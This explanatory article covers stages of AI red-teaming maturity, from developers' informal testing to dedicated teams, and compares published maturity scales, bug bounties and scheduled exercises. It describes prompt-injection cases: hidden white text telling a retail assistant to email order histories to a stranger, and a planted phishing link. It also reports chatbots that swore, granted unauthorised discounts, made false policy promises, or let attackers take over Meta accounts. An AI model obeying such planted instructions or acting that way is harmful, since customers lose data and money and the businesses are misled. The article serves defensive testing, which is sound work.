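# Stages of maturity in AI red teaming, from informal testing to dedicated adversarial teams

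## What AI red teaming is and what its stages are

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with permission, to find security or safety failures. The system may be a language model on its own, but more often it is a product that combines a model with instructions, documents, databases and other software. Testers try to make the system leak data, do things it should not do or produce content that its rules forbid, and then report what worked so that the people responsible can fix the system. Organisations' efforts range from one developer typing hostile questions into a chat window to a permanent staff of specialists. Several bodies have described this range in maturity models, which are scales that sort an organisation's practice into ordered stages.

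The term "red teaming" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. By the 1990s, organisations were hiring "tiger teams" of experts for similar work. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted what was then the largest AI red teaming exercise in history.

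Military red teaming also meant questioning the plan itself. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Defense created units to challenge widely shared assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has largely dropped this practice: testers look for flaws in a finished model but rarely ask whether the product makes sense, or what happens once the model is used by real people alongside other software. They would start red teaming when a product is first conceived, well before there is a system to attack. Their criticism has some merit, since the scales for grading adversarial testing apply almost entirely to systems already built.

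### The basic terms

A retailer might build a customer-service assistant on a large language model. The assistant reads the retailer's help pages, product reviews and any document a customer uploads. It can also call tools, which means its output can trigger functions in other software, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or sending an email. The developers have given it standing instructions, which include keeping to the shop's business and getting a human's approval for any refund above £50.

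A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its rules forbid. The attacker is the user. For example, a customer might word a request so that a shop's AI assistant writes abuse about a rival shop or recites its confidential instructions.

Prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or document, that divert it from its user's task. Suppose a customer asks for a summary of a warranty document from an outside seller, and the document contains a line of white text on a white background telling the model to email the customer's order history to a stranger. The customer cannot see the line, but the model reads it and may obey, because it cannot reliably tell which instructions to follow. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, describes a similar case in which an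 attacker posts a product review containing a phishing link and the assistant copies the link into its summary. The guide also uses "prompt injection" for attacks that a user types directly. Anyone comparing two test reports should therefore check which definition each uses, because a count based on the broader one will include attacks that another tester would list as jailbreaks.

Tools increase the harm a diverted assistant can do, since it can now pay out money as well as write a bad sentence. They also add possible causes of failure outside the model. At the Black Hat conference in 2024, researchers presented exploits against Microsoft's Copilot assistant that, according to OWASP, mostly abused weak search permissions rather than the model itself. The retailer could easily have the same problem. If its assistant can look up any customer's order by number, that is a fault in the permissions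 that a better model would not fix.

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have. The retailer's might list a fraudster who wants refunds and has only the chat window, a marketplace seller who can plant text in reviews, and an employee who can edit the help pages. Each calls for different tests. Majumdar and colleagues observe that most AI experts leave insiders, such as this employee, out of consideration. For drawing up a threat model, OWASP borrows four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did that well enough.

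Before testing starts, the parties agree on written rules of engagement, which set out what testers may attack, which methods they may use, who will do the testing, and when to stop. Under the rules in *Building an AI Red Team Program*, a chapter of an online practitioner handbook, testers may prove that they can reach customer records but may not copy the whole database.

Most test reports lead with the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result under a stated attack set, number of tries and scoring rule. If *k* of *n* attempts succeed, the rate is *k/n*. The conditions matter more than the formula, because a model's output varies from run to run and the same attack can fail on one try and succeed on the next. For example, an attack that succeeds in 2% of tries has a rate of 2% when each try is counted separately. If the attacker gets 50 tries and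 needs only one success, the chance of success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, assuming the tries are independent. Both figures accurately describe the same weakness. *Continuous Red Teaming*, another chapter of the same handbook, sets a target of under 5% for systems in live use, but readers can't tell whether a system meets it without knowing the attack set and the number of tries.

Red teaming also requires a way to tell which attack attempts succeeded. A payment log is enough to confirm an unauthorised refund, but whether a reply is insulting or misleading is a matter of judgement. When there are thousands of replies, testers usually rely on an automated judge, a model or classifier that decides whether each attempt succeeded. The judge makes mistakes, which affect the attack success rate.

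The build pipeline (often CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery) is the series of automated steps that test and release each change to software. The retailer's assistant changes whenever someone edits its instructions, connects a new tool or moves it to a newer model, and any of these changes can bring back an old vulnerability. A regression test is a stored test that checks whether a fixed failure has returned. Once the developers have fixed the failure caused by the white-text document, they can keep the document and test every later version with it. An adaptive attack, unlike a stored test or an attack from a fixed list, is one that the attacker changes in response to the defence. For example, the seller who learns that the shop now strips out white text will look for another place to hide the instruction.

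### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark tests every model on the same fixed questions so that people can compare the scores. The retailer might use one to choose between two models. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats simulating an adversary as the defining feature of red teaming, and a benchmark does not do this. By that strict standard, a scan that replays a stored list of attacks is closer to a benchmark than to red teaming. Both handbook chapters nevertheless count such scans as red teaming, and this broader usage is probably now more common.

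A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into computer systems, usually through faults in software or its configuration, such as an unpatched server or a guessable password. Success is usually clear, because the tester either obtains the administrator's credentials or doesn't. OWASP points out that success is less clear with generative AI. A harmful or biased answer can count as a finding even if nobody has broken into anything, and because outputs are probabilistic, testers need statistics to tell a successful attack from ordinary error. If a model normally answers correctly a little over 90% of the time, a few extra wrong answers may or may not be the result of an attack. A penetration tester could also examine a retailer's web server and payment system thoroughly without testing how its AI model responds to hidden text in an uploaded document.

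Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should be a branch of conventional security red teaming, because real attackers do not respect the division between the two. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. Every AI paper involved an attack on an AI component, and none of the conventional papers did. The AI papers, in turn, reported none of the conventional steps of planning before the engagement, scanning and vulnerability analysis. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do at work, but Sinha and colleagues connect the gap to AI testers often lacking the rules of engagement, structured threat modelling, responsible disclosure procedures and mature tools that security testers have.

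Sinha and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from other software and that security practices would impose the wrong structure on a field still changing fast. The strongest evidence for this view is that many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, while a small code change closes most software holes. Sinha and colleagues reply that security teams have managed unfixable flaws before, such as Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, by blocking particular exploits and layering defences around the weak part. Their case looks strong for a product like the retailer's assistant, where an attacker could obtain a refund or a customer's order history by exploiting the model, the permissions or both.

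An audit is a check of an organisation's controls against a standard, by people independent of those who built the system. *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association for security guidance, calls for such an assessment at least once a year. Its companion document, *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers*, directs auditors to look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists. An auditor can therefore confirm, without sending any hostile prompts, that the retailer ran a test in March and closed its findings. Red teams generally produce the evidence that auditors inspect, although the implementation guidelines let assessors include adversarial testing where it applies.

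### Four stages of practice

Most of what organisations do under the name falls into four stages, which differ in how much standing commitment they require.

| Stage | Tools | People | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informal testing.** Developers try hostile prompts by hand, without a plan or fixed records, and act on user reports. | The product's own chat window; attack prompts from public lists | Developers, alongside their other work | Scattered messages, screenshots and complaints |
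| **Scheduled exercise.** A planned, time-limited manual attack with a scope, named testers and a report. | A threat model, rules of engagement, a test copy of the system | Named testers from inside or outside the organisation | A dated report with ranked findings |
| **Automated scanning.** Software sends stored or generated attacks to the system whenever it changes or on a timetable. | Scanning software in the build pipeline; usually an automated judge | Engineers who maintain the attack set and read the results | Logs and attack success rates for each version |
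| **Dedicated team.** Permanent staff whose main job is to attack the organisation's AI systems and develop new attacks. | All of the above, plus attack software of the team's own | Full-time specialists | New attacks, retest records, results over several versions |

*Building an AI Red Team Program* opens by saying that most organisations start by asking a developer to "try and break the bot". It gives no figures, but this is plausible. The later steps are less predictable. A bank with a long-standing security budget may hire outside testers before its own developers have tried anything, and a small software company may install a scanner in an afternoon and never test manually.

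The stages are also cumulative. A company with a dedicated team still needs to scan every release, and its developers will still type hostile prompts into the chat window when they change something. A company at a higher stage therefore does more kinds of testing and relies less on people's spare time. However, the work added at a later stage does not necessarily find more failures than the work of an earlier one. A week with a skilled outside tester can turn up failures that a year of nightly scans has missed.

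### The published scales and where they disagree

The practitioner handbook contains two different four-level scales, one in chapter 45 (*Building an AI Red Team Program*) and one in chapter 38 (*Continuous Red Teaming*). *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), from the security training organisation SANS Institute, is a 15-item questionnaire with one item that rates adversarial testing from 0 to 5. That item feeds into a wider model with five stages, which run from "Unaware/Ad Hoc" to "Optimizing/Adaptive" (Cochran, 2026, *SANS AI Security Maturity Model eBook*). A score of 4 on the adversarial testing item is therefore different from Stage 4 overall.

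Two further scales are much broader. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* appeared in May 2026 and takes its five levels from the Capability Maturity Model, an older scale from software engineering. OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment has three levels across eight domains. It adapts an earlier OWASP scale for ordinary software, according to a summary by the security vendor Tripwire. OWASP has since introduced a separate maturity framework for AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*.

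| Scale | What it rates | Levels, lowest to highest | Place of a dedicated team |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Building an AI Red Team Program* (chapter 45) | A red team programme | 1 reactive: user reports and bounties; 2 periodic: yearly outside assessments; 3 continuous: automated scans in the build pipeline; 4 adversarial: an internal team devising new attacks | Level 4 |
| *Continuous Red Teaming* (chapter 38) | A red team programme | 1 ad hoc and reactive; 2 structured and repeatable; 3 proactive and integrated, with tests on every change; 4 adversarial emulation and continuous improvement | "Dedicated mandate" at level 2 |
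| SANS Institute, adversarial testing item | One part of AI security | 0–1 no AI-specific testing; 2 standard penetration tests that include AI systems without depth; 3 basic adversarial emulation; 4 a dedicated programme and automated tests in the build pipeline; 5 continuous validation and autonomous detection of new techniques | Score 4 |
| Cloud Security Alliance | A whole AI security programme | 1 initial; 2 repeatable; 3 defined; 4 capable; 5 efficient | No category for red teaming |
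| OWASP AI Maturity Assessment, in Tripwire's summary | AI practice across eight domains | From 1, ad hoc awareness, to 3, fully integrated and continuously optimised processes | None given; testing belongs to the Verification domain |

The two chapters differ most on staffing. Chapter 38 places a dedicated mandate, rules of engagement and defined campaigns at level 2. In chapter 45, level 2 means a yearly visit from outsiders, and a dedicated internal team appears only at the highest level. Part of this difference is wording, since a mandate might belong to one employee for two days a week. But the chapters also differ on whether an organisation should start by building its own capacity or buying it in, and an assessor who uses them interchangeably will grade the same company differently.

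For a score of 4, SANS requires both the dedicated programme and the automated pipeline tests, which chapter 45 keeps separate. It also requires full coverage of the attack steps in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Adversarial emulation means imitating how particular attackers operate. SANS places a basic form of it at 3, before automation, while chapter 38 puts automation at level 3 and emulation at the highest level. Chapter 45 uses "continuous" to describe the automated scans at level 3, while SANS uses it for the highest score.

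The choice of scale can reverse the ranking of two companies. One imaginary retailer employs two people full time to invent attacks by hand and has no automated tests. Another scans its assistant before every release and employs nobody to attack it. By chapter 45's wording, the first has the distinguishing feature of level 4 and the second is at level 3. By chapter 38, the first is at level 2, because it runs no tests on each change, and the second is at or near level 3. On the SANS item, each has only part of what a score of 4 requires.

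At level 4, the top level in chapter 45, the internal team develops attacks "against model weights", the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. Many companies rent a model through an outside provider's interface and never hold the weights, an arrangement that Cloud Security Alliance treats as a separate deployment type. Taken literally, the phrase excludes these companies from level 4, however good their testers are. A sensible reading would be that level 4 requires new attacks on whatever the organisation runs.

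The two broad scales cannot resolve these differences because neither rates red teaming separately. The Cloud Security Alliance grades an entire enterprise's security programme in twelve categories, including governance, data security and incident response, and warns that the model does not establish whether any particular AI project is secure. It also describes its levels as "qualitative, not quantitative". A company could reach level 4 in several categories without anyone having seriously red-teamed its assistant. OWASP's assessment has a domain for testing, but that domain also covers validation and architecture reviews.

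All five scales rest on the judgement of practitioners. Cochran reports that SANS validated its model through field assessments with practitioners and had a panel review it. In *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, Mogull (2026) reports that the overall structure of the Cloud Security Alliance's model drew more than 600 comments and suggestions in public review. He adds that the control objectives, the specific indicators an assessor checks, had not yet been publicly reviewed when the model came out. This scrutiny can catch unclear wording and steps that no real company follows, but it cannot establish that organisations on higher levels suffer fewer successful attacks.

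The handbook is less well supported. It is not peer reviewed, and its chapter *Continuous Red Teaming* gives precise figures for its levels without citing a source. It claims that programmes at level 1 take 15 to 20 days on average to fix a finding, and that programmes at level 3 take under three. The chapter mentions no survey. The averages most likely come from a sample script just before the claim, which uses invented data in which level 1 fixes take 14 and 18 days and level 3 fixes take one and two.

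## Informal testing by developers

At a small retailer, informal testing of a new customer-service assistant may take one afternoon in the week before launch. The developer who built it opens the chat window, pastes in a few jailbreaks from a public list, asks for the confidential instructions and tries to get a refund without an order number. When one of these attempts works, the developer adds a line to the instructions and moves on. *Continuous Red Teaming* describes a similar lowest level, at which a launch, an incident or an audit prompts the testing, the attacks come from public lists and aren't tailored to the product, and nobody tracks whether findings lead to fixes. After launch, developers learn of further failures from customers, journalists and outside researchers.

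### What a quick test finds and what it misses

An afternoon of informal testing can catch embarrassing failures. In January 2024 a customer of DPD, a UK parcel firm, asked its chatbot to write a poem criticising the company and then to swear. It did both, and DPD disabled it soon afterwards, according to Mint's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'*. A developer who had made the same two requests before launch would probably have seen the same result. Testers don't need much AI expertise. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, describes how the social media company Snap paid outside hackers to attack its AI features. One of Snap's safety staff was surprised that many of them knew little about AI and still got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

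The main weakness of informal testing is that developers test only for failures they can imagine. In early 2026 Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began telling shoppers about its "mother". Judging by the company's comments to the press, the cause was scripts written years earlier, which Olive probably recited when a customer typed something that looked like a birthdate. Few people looking for jailbreaks would think to enter a birthday. Woolworths removed the script after customers complained. Testers who send only hostile prompts will also miss harmful answers to harmless questions, as when Google's AI search summaries told users that eating rocks could be healthy.

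Developers also tend to test in their own language. Ofcom cites work by ActiveFence, a safety company, whose specialists in fields such as child safety and hate speech wrote more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages. Native speakers wrote or translated the prompts. The Bengali ones drew on anti-Hindu nationalist phrases from Bangladesh, which someone translating English insults would be unlikely to think of.

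Other failures appear only rarely, or only after a long conversation. A UK shop owner claimed on Reddit that a customer had talked his chatbot into a 25% discount and then bargained it up to 80%, on an order of more than £8,000. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* reported the story in February 2026. It is unverified, but the pattern is plausible, and a developer who stops after one refusal would miss this kind of failure. An expert told Ofcom that firms are less inclined to fix failures that take more than 20 exchanges to produce, because ordinary users rarely talk that long. That reasoning is weaker when a customer can save thousands of pounds by persisting.

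Connected tools are probably the most serious gap in informal testing, because the harm may never appear in the chat window. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes a common feature that lets customers have a transcript of the chat emailed to them. The security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire found that some chatbots did not properly check who was asking, so an attacker could send someone else a phishing message from the company's own support address. A tester who read only the chatbot's replies could easily have missed this flaw. Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents* reports that De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in a few weekends of testing such assistants by hand. Intigriti, a bounty platform he helped to found, has an interest in the story.

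### The Meta account takeovers

Meta had a much more public failure with a connected tool. In March 2026 it introduced an AI support assistant that could handle account problems from start to finish, including password resets, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects allegations about companies' conduct, quotes Meta's claim at the time that the system could prevent account takeovers by detecting suspicious combinations of changes.

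On 31 May, word spread on Telegram that Meta's AI assistant would add a new email address to an existing Instagram account (Krebs on Security, 2026). According to a report quoted in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026), the assistant then sent the verification code to that new address. Entering the code therefore proved only that the attackers controlled an address they had just supplied. Attackers took over the dormant Obama White House account and the account of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant, and posted pro-Iranian images. Meta announced on the Monday that it had fixed the problem. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the same Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked.

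The press reports do not establish whether the model mishandled the request or the reset function lacked an identity check. A tester could have exposed either fault by setting up two accounts, signing in to one and asking the assistant to change the email address on the other. This test takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of language models.

### How to run a useful half-day session

Ofcom points out that red teaming can be as small as one person looking at a few harms. With some preparation, half a day is enough for a useful session.

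The session should start from a list of harms, because a list of jailbreaks will steer testers towards whatever is popular online. For the retailer, four or five harms would be enough: a refund to the wrong person, another customer's order details, an email to a stranger, dangerous advice, and a false promise about price or policy. False promises matter because they can bind the company. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but lost the case. Sauter's *OWASP Red Teaming*, a blog post from the testing-software vendor Promptfoo, recommends involving legal and marketing staff early, since they can often judge such risks better than engineers.

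For each harm, testers can use Ofcom's three kinds of scenario: ordinary questions, deliberate misuse, and attempts to get past the filters, for example by misspelling words. For each tool, they should also ask what it could do to someone other than the user.

Someone who did not build the feature should type the test prompts. A customer-service employee is a good choice because they know how customers write and what they try to get away with. The developer can sit alongside and watch the tool logs. If many customers write in Polish or Urdu, the session needs someone who speaks that language. Everyone should agree beforehand which accounts and systems the testers may access.

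Each attempt needs a record that would let a stranger repeat it six months later. The retailer's record of the white-text attack might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | Private data sent to a stranger |
| Exact input | The customer's message, word for word, and the uploaded warranty file |
| Model version | The provider's full version name, with the date |
| Settings | Randomness setting, version of the standing instructions, connected tools, test account |
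| Output | The full reply, and the log entry for an email to an outside address |
| Result | 2 successes in 5 runs |

A single refusal proves little because a model usually picks each word or word fragment at random from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can get a different response the next time. An attack that works one time in ten will fail five times in a row about 59% of the time, so five refusals mainly rule out attacks that work often. Five runs per attempt are still a fair compromise for a short session, since testing 20 different attempts then takes 100 conversations, or a little over three hours at two minutes each.

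Testers should change their plan when an attack partly works. According to Ofcom, models that withstand single techniques often fail against a combination of them, and a person can follow up a partial success immediately. Scoring also needs more than pass and fail. ActiveFence's five-point scale separates a proper refusal from a reply in which the model did not recognise the request or produced nonsense. A nonsensical answer to a dangerous request does no harm today, but it shows that the model failed to recognise the danger, and a more capable successor might give a usable answer.

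The team should keep every successful attack after fixing the fault behind it. They can rerun these attacks by hand before the next release and later use them as regression tests in an automated pipeline.

### Reports from users

Once the assistant is live, customers will send it things no tester thought of. The retailer needs an easy way for customers to report bad answers and a named person who reads the reports. Ofcom also describes spot checks, in which staff read a random sample of live replies at regular intervals. It considers them among the simplest and least rigorous methods, but they can catch failures that nobody reports.

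Reports can also be false. In spring 2026, viral posts claimed that users had got McDonald's support assistant to debug code. A source told Fast Company (*No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*) that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the screenshots were probably fraudulent. A month earlier, Chipotle had dismissed a nearly identical claim about its own bot, which does not use generative AI. But similar stories about Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, were true. Users and researchers got it to produce material unrelated to shopping, including a list of places to obtain dangerous chemicals.

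A screenshot alone isn't enough to confirm a reported attack, so staff should look for the conversation in the logs and run the same input several times. The report is doubtful if the conversation isn't in the logs, but if it is, the report is valid even when the attack fails on every rerun, because the model's output varies between runs.

### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws, under published rules. For an AI product, the rules have to specify which bad outputs qualify, or the company will pay for every rude sentence that someone gets the model to produce.

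OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. It accepts reports of attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent, a model that acts through tools, and makes it leak the user's data or take a harmful action. The hijack must work at least 50% of the time. This threshold keeps staff from spending time on flukes, but it excludes real weaknesses, because an attacker who shows the same hidden text to thousands of users can benefit from a hijack that works far less often. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI runs separate private campaigns for particular harms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered one model in one product. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions, and possible smaller awards for partial success. Such a narrow task makes entries fairly easy to judge.

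Google introduced a dedicated AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that the top base reward is $20,000, which multipliers can raise to $30,000. The programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, although Google still wants to hear about them through another channel. SecurityWeek groups all three as content-related issues, so "prompt injection" here may mainly mean instructions that users type themselves. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* reports that the company had by then paid over $430,000 for AI-related issues. That total doesn't show how many reports staff had to read to find the ones worth paying for.

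Curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, is not an AI product, but its experience shows how heavy this work can become. The project began offering bounties in 2019 and by mid-2025 had paid just over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reported that about 20% of submissions so far that year were worthless AI-written text and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. According to LWN, a news site for open-source developers, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, tried several remedies. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Those he banned could open new accounts, and public shaming worked only to some degree. The project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

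Better reports did not reduce curl's workload. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) found that after curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March, worthless submissions had mostly stopped and 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, but the volume was about double the 2025 rate. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026). At April's confirmation rate of 15–16%, that means roughly one real vulnerability to fix each week and six other reports to read and rule out.

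The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, judged the break a success but admitted that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained from it. He had feared a backlog, but none arrived. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted seven reports in the first week back, one of them a confirmed low-severity vulnerability. By contrast, a retailer whose assistant is paying out fraudulent refunds could not leave reports unread for a month.

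Sorting AI reports may take even longer, because staff often have to run an attack several times to see whether it works. OpenAI assigns two teams to the sorting. Sauter recommends adding AI products to a bounty only after the company has red-teamed them and dealt with the most critical risks. That order makes sense because the retailer would otherwise pay outsiders for faults its own staff could find in half a day. Until the retailer has someone with regular hours for sorting reports, a reporting address without rewards is the better choice.

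### Signs that informal testing is no longer enough

The clearest sign that someone needs to plan an attack on the whole system is a new tool that lets the assistant issue refunds, change account details or send email. Access to sensitive data is an equally good reason. Sauter would give priority to any application that faces customers, handles sensitive data or acts without human intervention, and to products sold to other businesses, whose customers would inherit the faults.

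Frequent changes call for automated testing. If the retailer has stored 30 successful attacks and reruns each five times, every change requires 150 conversations, or about five hours of typing. A team that updates its assistant weekly will soon start skipping the tests if it has to run them by hand.

If developers learn about most serious failures from customers or the press, their informal testing is missing too much. But they can reasonably keep testing informally for years if their assistant answers questions from public help pages and has no tools or customer data.

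## Scheduled manual exercises

In a scheduled exercise, the organisation decides beforehand what testers will attack, for how long, and who must act on the results. The retailer might hold one before it lets its assistant issue refunds. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), from the Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, divides such an exercise into 15 steps, with five each for planning, attacks, and reporting and repair. The institute revised the guide in March 2025 after a trial on a system that, like the retailer's assistant, looks up documents before answering. OWASP's January 2025 red teaming guide gives less detail on the order of work but more on the terms under which testers operate, which OWASP calls the engagement framework.

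### Before launch or on a calendar

The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends that the first exercise take place before release, mainly to avoid expensive rework, and that testers start analysing risks while the product is still being planned. The schedule also needs time for repairs. If an exercise finds a fault the day before launch, the retailer has to either delay the launch or release the product with the fault.

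The institute recommends repeating the exercise periodically after release and after significant changes, such as a model update, new standing instructions or a different set of defences. These later exercises can cover one component or one threat at a time. It makes more sense to schedule them around major changes than to rely on a fixed annual date. If the retailer tests only in March and connects a refund tool in April, customers will use that tool for eleven months before anyone tests it. The annual date is still useful as a backstop, and it is easy to budget for and easy for an auditor to check.

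The product's manager or the security department starts the process with a written proposal. According to an annex from the Japan AI Safety Institute, this includes the purpose, the target system, the schedule, the team and the estimated cost. Senior management then approves or rejects the proposal.

### Threat model and scope

Testers need something more specific to work from than a threat model, which lists the likely attackers. The Japan AI Safety Institute has them develop risk scenarios in a group discussion. The testers explain which attacks might work and where. Data scientists and IT staff judge whether each attack is feasible and how far the damage could spread, and the product's manager and risk staff estimate the cost to the business. The scenarios must cover seven areas: toxic output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. The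 effort can vary by area. For example, a system that handles no personal data needs little work on privacy.

Each risk scenario then becomes one or more attack scenarios, which the institute breaks down into three questions. For the marketplace seller who plants instructions in a product review, they would be:

- Does the planted text get past the input filters and reach the model?
- Does the model obey it?
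- Does the resulting action get past the later checks and do damage?

Recording the answers separately shows which defence worked. If the model follows the seller's instructions but the email tool blocks messages to outside addresses, no data leaks, and the retailer learns that it is relying on a single defence.

OWASP asks for a scope that states precisely which models and systems the testers will attack, which kinds of test they will use, and what they must leave alone. The Japanese guide calls for testing the whole system, because a secure model from an outside provider does not make the product around it secure. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks to language model applications supports this, ranking excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs) third. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls excessive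 agency the risk on which expert judgement and incident records agree most clearly. If the retailer has to shorten its exercise, it should therefore keep the refund and email tools in scope.

### Rules of engagement

OWASP divides the rules of engagement into three groups. Operational guidelines cover the test environment, approved tools, record-keeping, communication and emergencies. Safety controls cover data handling, access to the model and ways to undo changes. Ethical boundaries cover privacy, restricted content and sensitive topics. The retailer's rules might allow testers to issue refunds only to test accounts whose payments move no real money, and require them to stop and call a named manager if they see a real customer's details.

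The Japan AI Safety Institute adds a decision about whether testers should only point out that an attack is possible, provide evidence that it would probably work, or carry it out. Demonstrated attacks are harder for a sceptical manager to dismiss, but they put the system at more risk. The parties also agree on criteria for stopping and on what to do if a real attack occurs during the exercise, since staff might mistake it for the test.

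An exercise can flood the security staff with alerts, so the institute suggests asking them to suppress some alerts during the exercise. But it also wants the report to record whether the system's operators noticed successful attacks, and they can hardly notice them with the alerts off. One compromise is to suppress alerts for most of the exercise and switch them back on for a final day, when testers repeat their best attacks without warning the security staff.

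If the retailer rents its model, the provider's terms also apply. They may limit the number of queries, which rules out tests that flood the service.

### Choosing the testers

The Japan AI Safety Institute requires the people who plan and run the attacks to be independent of the product's manager. They can be the organisation's own staff, a hired firm or outside subject experts.

Internal staff already know the product and can start quickly, and they are the practical choice when legal or commercial secrecy keeps outsiders away. But they may share the developers' assumptions about how customers behave. A hired firm brings experience from other systems and has less reason to protect the product, but it needs time to learn the product. The institute advises a contract that covers confidential information and security measures, bans subcontracting, allows audits where necessary and settles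 liability for accidents. According to its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, OWASP has also published criteria for judging such firms.

Subject experts may know little about attacking models, but they recognise harmful answers that others would accept. OWASP describes a test of a car manufacturer's Japanese chatbot. When testers asked in English about the legal alcohol limit for drivers, it answered with the law of English-speaking countries. A tester who didn't know Japanese law could easily have marked that answer correct. For the retailer, the expert is someone from its fraud department, who knows how people cheat on refunds. A hired tester working with that person will probably find more than two hired testers would.

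### Access to the system

Black-box testers know nothing about the system's internals, white-box testers have full information, and grey-box testers have some. Black-box testing comes closest to an outsider's position, but it uses up time, and a tester with ten days cannot spend months learning which tools the assistant has, as a fraudster can. For models built deeply into business processes, OWASP suggests grey-box testing or assuming that an attacker has already got in. The retailer should give testers the standing instructions, a list of tools and the logs, and have them note which attacks depended on inside knowledge. Testers will usually still have no access to the internals of a rented model.

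Testing the bare model, without the product's filters, instructions and tools, shows what it would do if the product's defences failed. This helps a company choose between models and is essential for one that trains its own. For the retailer, testing the whole product is more useful, because a harmful reply from the bare model might never reach a customer, and a test of the bare model would not reveal a permissions fault in the order database.

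Testers also need a test environment. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that hostile inputs can slow a live service or degrade a system that learns from its users, and that a test copy may behave differently from the live system. A reasonable approach is to run the exercise on a well-isolated copy and then confirm a few harmless results on the live service.

### The attack sessions

The Japan AI Safety Institute divides the attacks into three passes. Testers first try known attack methods, in individual prompts or short conversations, to learn which ones the model is vulnerable to. Automated tools can help here, but the institute warns that they report many false successes, so an expert has to check the results by hand. Testers then adapt the methods that worked to each scenario, working backwards from the harm. If the aim is to send an order history to a stranger, for example, they work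 out what the model would have to output for the email tool to send it. Finally, they run the full sequence against the whole system and adjust it after each response. This order saves effort because one way of overriding the standing instructions may work in half a dozen scenarios.

Testers can work towards assigned goals or explore freely. Assigned goals ensure that somebody attacks the refund tool, and they make results easier to compare across exercises. Free exploration can reveal problems that the planners never considered. The retailer could give each tester goals for most of the week and leave one day for free exploration.

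Before the sessions start, the team decides what counts as success and how many times to repeat each attack. In an OWASP example, testers flag a prompt that succeeds after 15 attempts. An attack that works one time in ten still has about a 21% chance of failing in all 15 attempts.

The institute recommends capturing manual attacks through a proxy, a program that relays and logs all traffic between the tester and the system. When the sessions end, testers ask the system's owners to delete temporary accounts and restore any defences they had relaxed. This step is easy to forget, and skipping it would leave the retailer less secure than before the exercise.

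### Severity, report and retest

OWASP suggests four severity levels. Critical findings need immediate attention, high findings need a rapid response, medium findings need a planned repair, and low findings go on a list for later. The level should reflect both how much damage an attack could do and how likely it is to succeed. A flaw that reveals the system prompt in most attempts may matter less than one that emails a customer's order history to a stranger in one attempt out of twenty. Testers should report critical flaws immediately instead of waiting for the final report.

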